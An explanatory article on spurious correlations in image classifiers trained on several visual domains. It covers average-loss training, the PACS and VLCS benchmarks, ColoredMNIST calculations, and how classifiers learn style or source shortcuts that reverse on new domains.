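# Spurious correlations and worst-domain accuracy in image classifiers trained on several visual domains

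## Visual domains, labels and the usual way of training a classifier

An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture one label from a fixed list, and its accuracy can fall sharply when the pictures change style. Salaudeen and Koyejo, in *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022), trained one to separate "urban" subjects (dogs, guitars, houses and people) from "non-urban" ones (elephants, giraffes and horses). The training data combined photographs with a set in which every urban subject was a painting and every non-urban subject was a cartoon. On a test set with that pairing swapped, the classifier was right 31.2% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

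A domain is a set of images that share a style, source or setting, such as cartoons, or photographs from one dataset. The link between paintings and urban subjects is a spurious correlation because it held in part of the training data but not in the test data. The classifier almost certainly relied partly on style to predict the label, since its accuracy was so far below chance. Such failures are a central concern in domain generalization, which means training on several domains to predict well on a domain never seen in training.

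### Training on the average loss

Most image classifiers today are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) splits such a network into two parts. The first turns the pixels into a shorter list of numbers, called features, and the second turns the features into a label. A feature may track the outline of a horse's head or the texture of brushstrokes. Both are present in the pixels, and the training labels don't indicate which one belongs to the object.

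Training measures error with a loss function, which compares the prediction for one image with the correct label and returns a number, zero or larger, that grows as the prediction gets worse. Under the common cross-entropy loss, the network gives every label a probability, and the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the correct label's probability. The loss is about 0.11 when that probability is 0.9 and about 4.6 when it is 0.01. The computer calculates the loss on a small batch of images, shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and moves on to the next batch, often for thousands of steps.

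Over a whole run this procedure pushes down the mean loss on the training images. Its technical name is empirical risk minimization, or ERM; average-loss training is a plainer name for the same thing. With several training domains the usual practice is to pool them. Suppose there are $S$ domains, and domain $d$ holds $N_d$ images $x$ with labels $y$. For a classifier $f$ and a loss function $\ell$, the average over all $N = N_1 + \dots + N_S$ images is

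$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{d=1}^{S}\sum_{j=1}^{N_d}\ell\big(f(x_j^{(d)}),\,y_j^{(d)}\big)$$

Every image counts the same here, so a domain with twice as many images has twice the weight. Li, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization*, average within each domain before averaging across domains:

$$\frac{1}{S}\sum_{d=1}^{S}\frac{1}{N_d}\sum_{j=1}^{N_d}\ell\big(f(x_j^{(d)}),\,y_j^{(d)}\big)$$

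This version gives all domains equal weight whatever their size. Under either formula, small gains in several domains can outweigh a large error in one. The network receives only pixels and a label, not the name of the domain.

### Some history: photo collections have signatures

In 2011, *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* gave an early demonstration that domains matter, using only photographs. Torralba and Efros tested whether a simple linear classifier could tell which of twelve then-popular image collections a picture came from. Trained on 1,000 images from each, it identified the right collection 39% of the time, against 8% for guessing, and its accuracy showed no sign of levelling off as they added training images. Subject matter explains part of this, since some collections contained more city streets and others more countryside. But when they used only cropped images of cars from five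 collections, a classifier still identified the source 61% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Side views were heavily overrepresented among the Caltech-101 cars, and racing cars among the ImageNet ones.

Torralba and Efros then measured the effect on recognition. For each of six collections, they trained a classifier to pick out pictures containing a car and tested it on all six. They scored the classifiers by average precision, which reaches 100 when every picture with a car ranks above every picture without one. The average score was 53.4 on the collection used for training and 27.5 on the other five. In one example, a classifier trained on a collection called MSRC found cars in MSRC but in none of the others.

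The losses were uneven, and some of the gap comes from how hard each test collection was. Classifiers for "person" trained on Pascal VOC or ImageNet even scored higher on other collections than on their own. The test sets held 50 car pictures among 1,050, so a random ranking would score about 5, and a score of 27.5 is badly degraded but still well above chance. The classifier in the opening example failed differently, by scoring below chance.

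Torralba and Efros attributed dataset bias to the way people select pictures for a collection, photographers' habits, inconsistent labelling, and the narrow range of negative examples, such as the pictures without cars used to teach a classifier what a car is.

The classifiers of 2011 relied on hand-designed image measurements and their scores are now outdated, but datasets still have recognizable signatures. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* repeats the naming experiment with modern neural networks on three large and diverse collections, YFCC, CC and DataComp, and reports 84.7% accuracy on held-out images, where guessing would give 33%. Recognizing the source becomes a problem when source and label are correlated in the training data, because the network can then also use the source to predict the label.

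### VLCS and PACS

Four of the six collections in the car experiment (Pascal VOC 2007, LabelMe, Caltech-101 and SUN09) make up VLCS, a standard benchmark for domain generalization named after their initials. It contains 10,729 photographs, according to Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*. Its five classes are those that all four collections share, and the classes differ greatly in size.

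| VLCS domain | Bird | Car | Chair | Dog | Person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC 2007 | 330 | 699 | 428 | 420 | 1,499 | 3,376 |
| LabelMe | 80 | 1,209 | 89 | 43 | 1,235 | 2,656 |
| Caltech-101 | 237 | 123 | 118 | 67 | 870 | 1,415 |
| SUN09 | 21 | 933 | 1,036 | 31 | 1,261 | 3,282 |

"Person" is the largest class in all four VLCS domains. Always answering "person" would be right for 61% of the Caltech pictures and 38% of the SUN09 pictures, so a middling accuracy on VLCS can be less impressive than it seems. *Domain-Agnostic Feature Modulation for Semi-Supervised Domain Generalization* (2025), using somewhat smaller counts, reports that the ratio of the largest class to the smallest is 4.6 in Pascal VOC and 61.9 in SUN09.

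Li and colleagues found benchmarks of this sort too easy and poorly motivated. Photographs are plentiful, so anyone who needs a classifier for one kind of photograph can usually collect more of that kind. Sketches and works in a particular artistic style are inherently scarce, so a classifier for them has to use what it learned from other kinds of images. In 2017 they assembled PACS, named after its four domains (photo, art painting, cartoon and sketch). Its 9,991 images fall into seven classes and come from Google Images and three existing collections, Caltech256, Sketchy and TU-Berlin. The totals in the last column below match those in *Using Diffusion Models as Generative Replay in Continual Federated Learning* (2024).

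| PACS domain | Dog | Elephant | Giraffe | Guitar | Horse | House | Person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo | 189 | 202 | 182 | 186 | 199 | 280 | 432 | 1,670 |
| Art painting | 379 | 255 | 285 | 184 | 201 | 295 | 449 | 2,048 |
| Cartoon | 389 | 457 | 346 | 135 | 324 | 288 | 405 | 2,344 |
| Sketch | 772 | 740 | 753 | 608 | 816 | 80 | 160 | 3,929 |

If photographs are the test domain in PACS, sketches make up 47% of the remaining images, so they get 47% of the weight in the plain average over images but only a third when averaging by domain. Class proportions also differ between domains. Houses account for 17% of the photographs and 2% of the sketches, so a picture's style carries a little information about its label. Style never determines the label, since every class occurs in every style, and Salaudeen and Koyejo had to rearrange the images to produce the pairing in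 the opening example.

PACS was harder than VLCS in a test by its creators, Li and colleagues. They compared a network trained and tested within one domain with a network trained on the other three domains and tested on that one. The second network performed worse, by an average of 20.2% in PACS and 10.0% in VLCS. Both benchmarks are still in regular use. *Negatives-Dominant Contrastive Learning for Generalization in Imbalanced Domains* (2026), for instance, describes VLCS as widely used.

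PACS and VLCS are also small by current standards. Yu and colleagues consider them too small to train a network from scratch, which is one reason nearly everyone starts with a network pretrained on a much larger collection, usually the labelled photographs of ImageNet. Training on PACS or VLCS then adjusts the network's existing parameters, a step called fine-tuning. In 2017 Li and colleagues fine-tuned AlexNet, an early network, on the pooled training domains of PACS. They got 54.1% on sketches after training on the other three styles, and 67.1% on average over the four possible choices of test domain. Three years later Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also minimized average loss, but they used a larger network, ResNet-50, added more variation to the training images and searched carefully over settings. They reached 79.1% on sketches and 85.7% on average, and most of the purpose-built methods of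 the time did no better.

### Doing well on average and doing well in the worst case

Domain generalization allows no images from the test domain during training, whereas domain adaptation allows unlabelled ones. Any domain generalization method therefore has to assume that some property of the relationship between images and labels stays the same across domains. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that methods differ in which property they assume is constant.

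What counts as success is less settled than the rules. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) states the goal as performing well on a larger set of possible domains, of which the training domains are only some. That can mean two things. Let $R_d(f)$ be the expected loss of classifier $f$ in domain $d$, let $\mathcal{E}$ be the set of possible domains, and let $p_d$ be the probability that domain $d$ turns up. Doing well on average means choosing $f$ to solve

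$$\min_f \sum_{d\in\mathcal{E}} p_d\,R_d(f)$$

and doing well in the worst case means solving

$$\min_f \max_{d\in\mathcal{E}} R_d(f)$$

Optimizing average performance requires an assumption about how often each domain will occur. Optimizing worst-case performance does not, but the result depends heavily on which domains $\mathcal{E}$ includes, because adding a single unusual domain can change which classifier is best.

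Average accuracy and worst-domain accuracy can diverge even on ordinary benchmarks. In Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's experiments, average-loss training on VLCS scored 77.4% on average over the four test domains. Accuracy was 97.6% on Caltech-101, 76.4% on Pascal VOC, 72.2% on SUN09 and 63.3% on LabelMe. The average would overstate the accuracy for someone whose photographs resemble LabelMe's. The worst-domain accuracy of 63.3% is only the lowest of four results, and accuracy on a domain outside the benchmark could be lower.

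A classifier that guards against the worst case by using only features whose link with the label is stable ignores other features that would help in a particular domain. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* points out that such a classifier is therefore unlikely to be the best one for any single domain. Salaudeen and Koyejo accept this limitation in their own method, which they call very conservative. They recommend it when the test domain may differ sharply from the training domains, and think ordinary training may be enough in many other settings.

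Average-loss training minimizes only the average loss over the training domains. A classifier that minimizes this average will use any feature that is informative about the label on average, even if that feature's relationship to the label changes from one domain to the next. It can therefore perform poorly on a large part of $\mathcal{E}$.

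## Why a classifier learns a correlation that reverses

Whether a classifier trained on the average loss works in a new domain depends on which of its features keep the same relationship with the label.

### What makes a correlation spurious

Let $Z$ be a feature of an image, such as the colour of its background, and let $P_d(Y\mid Z)$ be the probability of label $Y$ given that feature in domain $d$. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* defines a feature as stable if this probability is the same in every domain, and as unstable if there are two domains $d$ and $d'$ with

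$$P_d(Y=y\mid Z=z)\neq P_{d'}(Y=y\mid Z=z)$$

for some label $y$ and feature value $z$. A spurious correlation is a link between an unstable feature and the label, and a shortcut is a prediction rule that relies on such a link.

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the idea with cows and camels. Most cows in the training pictures stand in green pastures and most camels in deserts, so a network can reach a low training error by labelling green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel". It then misclassifies a cow on a beach. If 80% of the cows in one country's pictures stand in pastures and 90% in another's, the difference suggests that the link between cows and pastures is not stable.

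They also built a dataset, ColoredMNIST, in which the strength of each link is known exactly. It starts from MNIST, a set of grayscale handwritten digits. Digits 0 to 4 get a preliminary label of 0, and digits 5 to 9 get a preliminary label of 1. Flipping a random quarter of these labels gives the final labels. Each image is then coloured red if its final label is 1 and green if it is 0, except that the colour is switched with probability 0.1 in the first domain, 0.2 in the second and 0.9 in the third.

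The shape of the digit therefore matches the final label 75% of the time in every domain, while colour matches it 90%, 80% and 10% of the time in the three domains. Since the two labels are about equally common, the probability of label 1 given a red digit is also 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. The correlation between colour and label thus reverses in the third domain, where red digits usually have label 0 instead of label 1.

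A correlation can be spurious without reversing, and the drop from 90% to 80% already meets the definition. A rule based only on colour would score 80% in the second domain and 50% in a domain where colour and label were unrelated. It would score below 50% only if the correlation reversed, so a score far below chance is evidence of reversal and not just of a harder test.

Under this definition, a change in how common the labels are can make even a sensible feature unstable. Suppose that a roof-like outline appears in 90% of houses and 10% of other pictures in every domain. If houses make up 17% of the pictures, as in the photographs of PACS, a picture with that outline has a 65% chance of being a house. If they make up 2%, as in the sketches, the probability falls to 16%. Comparisons of domains therefore usually assume equal label proportions or reweight the images to make them equal.

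Stability also depends on which domains are compared. Salaudeen and Koyejo (2022) call a representation domain-invariant if its link with the label is constant across the training domains, and domain-general if that link is constant across all the domains that the same underlying process could produce. If colour had agreed with the label 85% of the time in both training domains of ColoredMNIST, it would have been domain-invariant, and nothing in the training data would have distinguished it from a stable feature.

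### Changed links and changed appearances

A classifier trained on photographs may do badly on sketches simply because it has never met pencil lines. This is a different problem from a reversed colour. Ye, Li and colleagues (2022), in *OoD-Bench*, separate the two by asking whether a feature occurs in both the training and the test data. Let $p$ and $q$ be the probability distributions of the training and test data, and consider only features that do not determine the label. Those that occur in just one of the two distributions form a set $\mathcal{S}$, and those that occur in both but have a different link with the label form a set $\mathcal{T}$. The two kinds of shift are then

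$$D_{\text{div}}=\frac12\int_{\mathcal{S}}|p(z)-q(z)|\,dz$$

$$D_{\text{cor}}=\frac12\int_{\mathcal{T}}\sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_{y}\big|p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)\big|\,dz$$

The first is diversity shift and the second is correlation shift. Both lie between 0 and 1, and the square root gives little weight to features that are rare in either distribution.

In ColoredMNIST, red and green each make up half of every domain, so the diversity shift for colour is zero. If the first two domains together are the training data, colour agrees with the label 85% of the time in training and 10% in the test domain. The probability of each label given each colour therefore differs by 0.75 between training and test, which makes the correlation shift 0.75. Between the two training domains, the correlation shift is only 0.1. Art style in PACS is close to the opposite extreme. When cartoons are the test domain, the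 training data contains no cartoons, so it has no link between cartoon style and label that could reverse.

Nobody knows the relevant features of real images in advance, so Ye and colleagues train a network to tell from an image and its label whether the pair comes from the training or the test data. They then estimate both shifts from the features the network has learned. In most of the datasets they measured, one shift dominates, such as diversity shift in PACS and correlation shift in ColoredMNIST. The method can also detect differences that people can hardly see, such as a non-trivial correlation shift between ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, a newer test set.

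The same pictures can produce either kind of shift. PACS has mostly diversity shift, but Salaudeen and Koyejo rearranged it into a test of reversal. In their version, paintings and cartoons occurred in both the training and the test data, and only their correlation with the label changed.

### Working out the result on ColoredMNIST

ColoredMNIST is simple enough that we can predict what average-loss training should do before running it. The classifier with the lowest possible average cross-entropy outputs the true probability of each label given the image in the pooled training data. The images don't show which domain they came from, so the classifier cannot apply a different colour rule in each domain.

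The calculation is easiest in log-odds. If an event has probability $p$, its log-odds are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is positive when the event is more likely than not. Let $s$ be $+1$ for digits 5 to 9 and $-1$ for digits 0 to 4, let $c$ be $+1$ for red and $-1$ for green, and let $a$ be the share of training images in which colour agrees with the label. The colour depends only on the final label, so once the label is fixed, shape and colour are independent. Bayes' rule then lets their log-odds add up:

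$$\ln\frac{P(Y=1\mid s,c)}{P(Y=0\mid s,c)} = s\,\ln\frac{0.75}{0.25} + c\,\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$$

Shape contributes $\ln 3\approx 1.10$ towards one label or the other. When the training data are equal numbers of images from the first two domains, $a$ is 0.85 and colour contributes $\ln\frac{0.85}{0.15}\approx 1.73$, so colour outweighs shape whenever they disagree. For a green digit 7 the sum is $1.10-1.73=-0.63$, and the classifier gives label 0 a probability of 65%. When shape and colour agree, it gives their shared label a probability of 94%.

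The classifier therefore always predicts the label that goes with the colour. This rule should be right on 85% of new images from the training domains, 10 percentage points better than shape alone, and on 10% of images from the third domain, 65 points worse than shape alone.

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, reach the same rule using squared-error loss instead. They reduce each picture to two bits, one for shape and one for colour, and find that the predictor that is best on average follows colour and is wrong 90% of the time after the reversal. Its loss is then 0.985, about twice the 0.5 of a predictor that always outputs zero, which favours neither label.

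The results are very different when either of the other two domains is used for testing, because the reversed domain is then part of the training data. If the classifier trains on the domains with 80% and 10% agreement, the average agreement is 45%. If it trains on those with 90% and 10%, the average is exactly 50% and colour carries no information. Because the opposite correlations nearly or exactly cancel, shape decides every prediction, and the expected accuracy is 75%. The last column below shows the scores that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz measured with average-loss training.

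| Colour agreement in the test domain | Average agreement in the training domains | Log-odds from colour | Log-odds from shape | Expected accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 45% | −0.20 | 1.10 | 75% | 72.7% |
| 80% | 50% | 0 | 1.10 | 75% | 73.2% |
| 10% | 85% | 1.73 | 1.10 | 10% | 10.0% |

The match on the reversed domain is exact to the decimal. The other two scores fall about two points short, as they would if the network identified the correct half of the digits about 95% of the time. Either errors on unusual handwriting or memorized label noise could produce that gap. The three scores average 52.0%, which is close to the accuracy of random guessing, although the classifier does not guess at random in any of the domains.

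For these scores, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose the networks' settings by accuracy on the training domains. When they instead chose among 20 settings by accuracy on labelled images from the reversed domain, average-loss training reached 30.0% there. Ye and colleagues got 29.9% with a similar procedure. Both results are well below chance, even though they relied on labelled images that would not be available for a real unseen domain.

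The result depends on the 25% label noise. With less than 15%, shape would predict the label better than colour in the pooled training data, and the classifier would follow shape whenever the two disagreed. Kamath and colleagues describe such a case, with 10% label noise and colours that agree with the label 80% and 75% of the time in the two training domains. The average-loss predictor now follows shape, and its accuracy stays at 90% when colour reverses, but its confidence still depends on colour. When shape and colour agree, it gives their shared label a probability of 97%, yet in a domain where colour agrees with the label only 10% of the time, that label is right just half the time. Its average loss rises from about 0.15 to 0.28.

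### When average-loss training should be enough

In ColoredMNIST, colour contains information about the label that shape lacks, because colour depends on the final label rather than the digit. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) describes a variant that removes this extra information by colouring each digit at random, then keeping or discarding the picture with a probability that depends on whether the colour matches the digit's class. The correlation between colour and label is as strong as before and still reverses in the third domain. But the probability of the label given the whole picture is now the same in all three domains, because colour adds no information about the label once the digit is known.

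*Causally Inspired Regularization Enables Domain General Representations* (Salaudeen and Koyejo, 2024) generalizes this distinction with causal graphs, in which an arrow runs from each cause to its effect. In the table, $Z_{\text{gen}}$ is a feature whose link with the label $Y$ is the same in every domain, and $Z_{\text{spu}}$ is a spurious feature. The domain influences $Z_{\text{spu}}$ in all three graphs, and the observed data combine both features.

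| Causal graph | Example | Is average-loss training enough? |
|---|---|---|
| $Z_{\text{gen}}\to Y\to Z_{\text{spu}}$ | Vaccination rates affect the spread of a disease, which causes coughing; the amount of coughing also varies with the season | No |
| $Z_{\text{gen}}\leftarrow Y\to Z_{\text{spu}}$ | A medical condition causes several symptoms, and only some of them vary with the season | No |
| $Y\leftarrow Z_{\text{gen}}\to Z_{\text{spu}}$ | The severity of an illness affects both readmission to hospital and length of stay, and hospitals differ in how long they keep patients | Yes |

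In the third graph, unlike the other two, $Z_{\text{spu}}$ gives no further information about $Y$ once $Z_{\text{gen}}$ is known. A hospital that knows exactly how ill a patient is gains nothing by also looking at the length of stay, so the predictor with the lowest average loss can ignore it. In the first two graphs, the spurious feature remains informative because it is a direct effect of the label, so a predictor that ignores it loses some training accuracy. ColoredMNIST follows the first graph, since the digit determines the label up to noise and the label determines the colour.

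The second graph also shows that a stable feature need not cause the label. Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, treats stable and causal features as equivalent and argues that a feature whose link to the label never changes must be causal. A symptom that accompanies a disease in the same way everywhere is a counterexample because it is an effect of the disease.

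Salaudeen and Koyejo take the positive result for the third graph from earlier work by Ahuja and colleagues. It applies to the predictor with the lowest possible average loss, and it requires the features to stay within fixed bounds. Real training uses a limited number of images and steps, and either limit can cause the classifier to use the shortcut despite this result.

### Why shortcuts appear even when the object is enough

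Nagarajan and colleagues identified two such effects in 2020 and named them geometric skew and statistical skew. Both can arise when the stable feature predicts every training label perfectly.

Geometric skew comes from the kind of solution that training tends to find. A large model can fit its training images in many ways, and in simple linear models gradient descent (the step-by-step procedure that lowers the loss) tends towards the fit with the smallest weights. Suppose the background gives the right label for 90% of the images. The model can use the background for those and handle the remaining 10% separately, for instance by memorizing incidental details of each picture. If the object is hard to recognize and the background is easy, this can require smaller weights than recognizing the object in every image. The final classifier then relies partly on the background, even though it could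 have fit the training images using the object alone.

Statistical skew comes from stopping after a finite time, and a small calculation shows how. Take a model with one weight $w$ on a perfect object feature and one weight $v$ on a background feature that agrees with the label in a share $a$ of the images. Under an exponential loss, which behaves like cross-entropy on images that the model already classifies well, the average loss is

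$$a\,e^{-(w+v)}+(1-a)\,e^{-(w-v)}$$

If both weights start at zero, the first step raises $v$ by $2a-1$ for every unit it adds to $w$, so with $a=0.9$ the background gets 80% as much weight as the object. $v$ then levels off at $\frac12\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$, about 1.10, while $w$ keeps growing logarithmically with training time. The background's relative weight therefore shrinks towards zero, but so slowly that in any run of realistic length it is still large enough to determine the prediction when the object is partly hidden or drawn in an unfamiliar way.

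Label noise makes the shortcut cheaper still, according to Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*. They study a linear model with enough spare features to memorize its whole training set of $n$ images. Let $\gamma$ be the share of images whose background matches the true label, and let $\eta$ be the share of labels that are wrong. A classifier based on the object has to memorize only the wrong labels, a share $\eta$. A classifier based on the background has to memorize every image where background and given label disagree, a share $\gamma\eta+(1-\gamma)(1-\eta)$. The difference is $(1-\gamma)(1-2\eta)$, and this is the quantity in their theorem. With high probability the shortcut has the smaller weights overall if

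$$\|w_{\text{obj}}\|^2-\|w_{\text{spu}}\|^2\;\ge\; n\,(1-\gamma)(1-2\eta)\,C$$

The left side is the extra weight needed to recognize objects instead of backgrounds, and $C$ is the average weight needed to memorize one image.

With $\gamma=0.9$ and correct labels, a classifier that uses the shortcut has to memorize an extra 10% of the images. The extra falls to 5% at 25% label noise and to zero at 50%. More data has the opposite effect, because the right side grows with $n$. Qiao and Low's simulations show both effects. With 1,000 images and a background that matched 99% of the labels, the trained model made almost no errors on the exceptional images when the labels were clean. Its errors on those images rose steadily with label noise and fell with more training images.

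It is less clear how far this explains failures on real pictures. Qiao and Low also used Waterbirds, a dataset of waterbirds and landbirds on backgrounds of water or land. After they changed 10% of the training labels, accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background fell from 86.7% to 61.4% with average-loss training, but it fell about as much with methods that in theory resist label noise.

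Qiao and Low suggest several reasons. Pretrained networks need fewer training steps, which leaves less time to memorize. The spurious feature also may not be the easier one to learn. For example, in a dataset of celebrity portraits where hair colour is the label and gender is the spurious feature, gender could well be harder to recognize than blond hair. And when several training domains each have their own spurious link, learning all the links could be harder than learning the object. They offer this last point as a hypothesis, and if true, it would favour training on many domains.

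### Unstable features that are still informative

Colour in ColoredMNIST is unstable by definition, but it is still the best predictor of the label in the reversed domain. Someone who knew about the reversal could answer 0 for red and 1 for green and be right 90% of the time, compared with 75% using shape.

The log-odds show when discarding such a feature lowers accuracy. Suppose colour agrees with the label in a fraction $a$ of test-domain images. The best classifier for that domain follows whichever feature has the larger log-odds, so its accuracy is the largest of 0.75, $a$ and $1-a$. Discarding colour lowers accuracy by 15 points when the agreement is 90% or 10%, and by 5 points when it is 80%. It doesn't lower accuracy when the agreement is between 25% and 75%, because the best classifier would follow shape in every case anyway. In principle, discarding colour also doesn't reduce accuracy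 under the third causal graph.

To gain those points a classifier has to know which way the link runs in the new domain. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* proves that unlabelled test images can be enough to find out. The stable feature has to be at least somewhat informative, and the two features have to be independent once the label and the domain are fixed. ColoredMNIST meets both conditions. In the reversed domain, 30% of the red pictures contain a digit from 5 to 9, which anyone can count without knowing a single label. Training has already established that this half of the digits has label 1 three times out of four and the other half one time out of four. If $r$ is the unknown share of red pictures with label 1, then

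$$0.30=0.75\,r+0.25\,(1-r)$$

and $r$ is 0.1. The reversal is now visible, and the classifier can use colour the other way round.

*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* tests an algorithm based on this idea on artificial data with the same structure, where the stable feature is right 75% of the time and the unstable one agrees with the label 10% of the time in the test domain. Average-loss training reached 9.9% accuracy there, and the algorithm reached 89.2%, close to the maximum of 90%. The algorithm also reached 88.6% on a second dataset that violates the independence condition, so the condition, though sufficient, is apparently not always necessary. The algorithm also works when the stable feature is weak, but it then needs more unlabelled images.

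In domain generalization, unlike domain adaptation, a classifier can only use colour as it worked in training or ignore it. If colour agrees with the label for either 90% or 10% of the images in a new domain, the colour rule has higher average accuracy than shape only when more than 81% of new domains are of the 90% kind. Its worst-case accuracy is 10%, however rare the other domains are.

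## Art style and photo source as shortcuts in PACS and VLCS

In ColoredMNIST, the shortcut is a colour that researchers added to the images. In 2022, Salaudeen and Koyejo used pictures from PACS and VLCS to build two tests in which the shortcut is art style or photo source. They regrouped the pictures without altering them, so that a style or source goes with one label in one domain and the other label in another domain.

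### Regrouping the pictures

The PACS version merges the seven classes into the two labels of the opening example, "urban" and "non-urban". The first of its three new domains contains urban cartoons and non-urban paintings. The second contains urban paintings and non-urban cartoons. The third contains the unaltered PACS photographs, with both labels. Sketches, the largest domain in PACS, do not appear.

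The VLCS version follows the same plan, with the labels "animate" (birds, dogs and people) and "inanimate" (cars and chairs). One domain takes its animate images from SUN09 and its inanimate images from LabelMe, and another does the reverse. Pascal VOC 2007 is unchanged, and Caltech-101 is left out. Since all the images are photographs, any shortcut must come from subtler differences between the SUN09 and LabelMe collections.

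For each set, Salaudeen and Koyejo trained three classifiers, each on two of the domains, and tested each one on the remaining domain. The table shows their results when training minimized the average loss. The image counts are derived from the class counts of the original benchmarks, assuming that Salaudeen and Koyejo used every image.

| Test domain | Urban or animate images | Non-urban or inanimate images | Accuracy |
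|---|---|---|---|
| PACS: urban cartoons, non-urban paintings | 1,217 | 741 | 31.2% |
| PACS: urban paintings, non-urban cartoons | 1,307 | 1,127 | 42.8% |
| PACS: photographs | 1,087 | 583 | 97.6% |
| VLCS: animate SUN09, inanimate LabelMe | 1,313 | 1,298 | 37.9% |
| VLCS: animate LabelMe, inanimate SUN09 | 1,358 | 1,969 | 47.1% |
| VLCS: Pascal VOC 2007 | 2,249 | 1,127 | 82.7% |

Salaudeen and Koyejo call the two sets Worst-Case-PACS and Worst-Case-VLCS in the 2022 version of their paper. In the version published in 2024, they rename the first set Spurious PACS and replace the second with Terra Incognita, a collection of camera-trap photographs of wildlife. The three PACS scores and their standard errors are the same in both versions, so the later table almost certainly reprints the earlier results and is not an independent repetition.

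### Cancelling and reversing the style link

The 97.6% on photographs is the easiest result to explain. When photographs are the test domain, the training data consist of both regrouped domains, which together contain every painting and cartoon in PACS exactly once. Among these, 64% of the paintings and 52% of the cartoons are urban. If the two domains get equal weight in training, the shares are 59% and 57%, so style barely predicts the label. The two opposite style links cancel, as the colour links do in ColoredMNIST when the training data include the reversed domain, so the classifier has to recognize objects to reach a low loss. Pretraining on ImageNet probably helps too, because it gives the network good features for photographs.

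The result is very different in the opening example, where the test domain contains the urban cartoons and non-urban paintings, so every painting among the 4,104 training images is urban and every cartoon is non-urban. Photographs come with both labels, so their style doesn't help predict the label.

Two rules fit all of these training images. One uses the object in every picture, and the other uses the object in photographs but only the style in paintings and cartoons. In ColoredMNIST, label noise made colour the better predictor, but here both rules can reach zero training error, so the outcome depends on which is easier to learn. In the test domain, the object rule would be right on nearly every picture, while the style rule would be wrong on all of them because each style now goes with the other label.

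The measured accuracy of 31.2% lies between these extremes. For a rough estimate of the mixture, suppose that style decides the prediction for a share $x$ of the test images, always wrongly, and that the classifier is right on a share $p$ of the others. Then

$$\text{accuracy}=(1-x)\,p$$

If $p$ is 97.6%, as on the photographs, style determines 68% of the predictions. If the classifier guesses whenever style does not determine the prediction, $p$ is 50% and the share is 38%. The same calculation gives 14% to 56% for the domain with urban paintings and non-urban cartoons. For the two regrouped VLCS domains, it gives 24% to 54% and 6% to 43%, using the 82.7% on Pascal VOC as the upper value of $p$.

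Style thus seems to be a stronger shortcut than photo source, although the ranges overlap. *Contrastive ACE* (2021) describes differences between the original benchmarks that would fit this pattern. Because of their styles, the domains of PACS differ much more from one another than those of VLCS. The objects in PACS are also larger and closer to the centre of the picture, which may be one reason accuracy on the unchanged domain is higher for PACS than for VLCS.

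Salaudeen and Koyejo also tested cancellation more directly, by adding a fourth domain to ColoredMNIST. When colour agreed with the label 90%, 80% and 70% of the time in the three training domains, a network trained on average loss scored 16.3% on the reversed domain. When they replaced the 70% domain with a 20% one, the score rose to 52.6%. The log-odds calculation for ColoredMNIST predicts a rise, because the change lowers the contribution of colour from 1.39 to 0.55, below the 1.10 from shape. But it predicts an accuracy of 75%, so the real network either still relied on colour more than an ideal one would or learned the shapes less well. Both scores are somewhat optimistic, because Salaudeen and Koyejo chose the training settings using labelled images from the test domain.

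### Why a score below 50% points to a reversed rule

When a test is hard, a classifier's predictions become less informative and, at worst, unrelated to the labels. With two equally common labels, such a classifier is right half the time, however often it predicts each one. Difficulty therefore lowers accuracy towards 50%, but not below it.

A classifier with 31.2% accuracy on a two-class task has information about the labels, since swapping its two answers would give 68.8%. Sampling error is much too small to explain the result, because with nearly 2,000 test images the standard error of a guessing classifier's accuracy is about one percentage point. The classifier was trained without labels from the test domain, so it must have learned the relationship between image features and labels from the training domains, where that relationship was reversed. *Abduction-Deduction Entanglement* (2026)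 gives the same explanation for accuracies of about 10% on ColoredMNIST.

The evidence that the classifier learned a reversed rule is weaker for one of the four regrouped domains, which has animate LabelMe and inanimate SUN09 images. The classifier scored 47.1% there, but always answering "animate" would score 41%, so the score alone does not show that it learned a reversed rule. Its scores on the other three domains are lower than any constant answer would achieve.

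A poor choice of training settings doesn't explain the low scores either. Salaudeen and Koyejo repeated the comparison, choosing settings by accuracy on labelled images from the test domain. The PACS scores rose only to 38.4% and 43.4%, and the VLCS scores to 41.1% and 50.8%.

A score below chance shows that some link reversed, but not which feature the network used. Paintings and cartoons differ in their outlines, colours and textures, any of which could be the shortcut. In VLCS, the two collections also differ in subject matter. By the original class counts, 93% of the inanimate LabelMe images are cars, whereas 53% of the inanimate SUN09 images are chairs. A network could have learned to associate street scenes with one label and indoor scenes with the other, without using traces left by the camera or anything similar. The changed mix of cars and chairs also makes the VLCS test harder,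 independently of any reversal.

### Dog breeds and backgrounds in Spawrious

Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023), in *Spawrious*, went further and generated the pictures as well, using the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion. Spawrious contains about 152,000 realistic images of four dog breeds (bulldog, dachshund, Labrador and corgi) against six backgrounds (beach, desert, dirt, jungle, mountain and snow). They ran a captioning model on the generated images and discarded those whose captions lacked keywords such as "dog". The filter seems to have worked well, since a recent segmentation model used in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) found a dog in more than 99.9% of the images.

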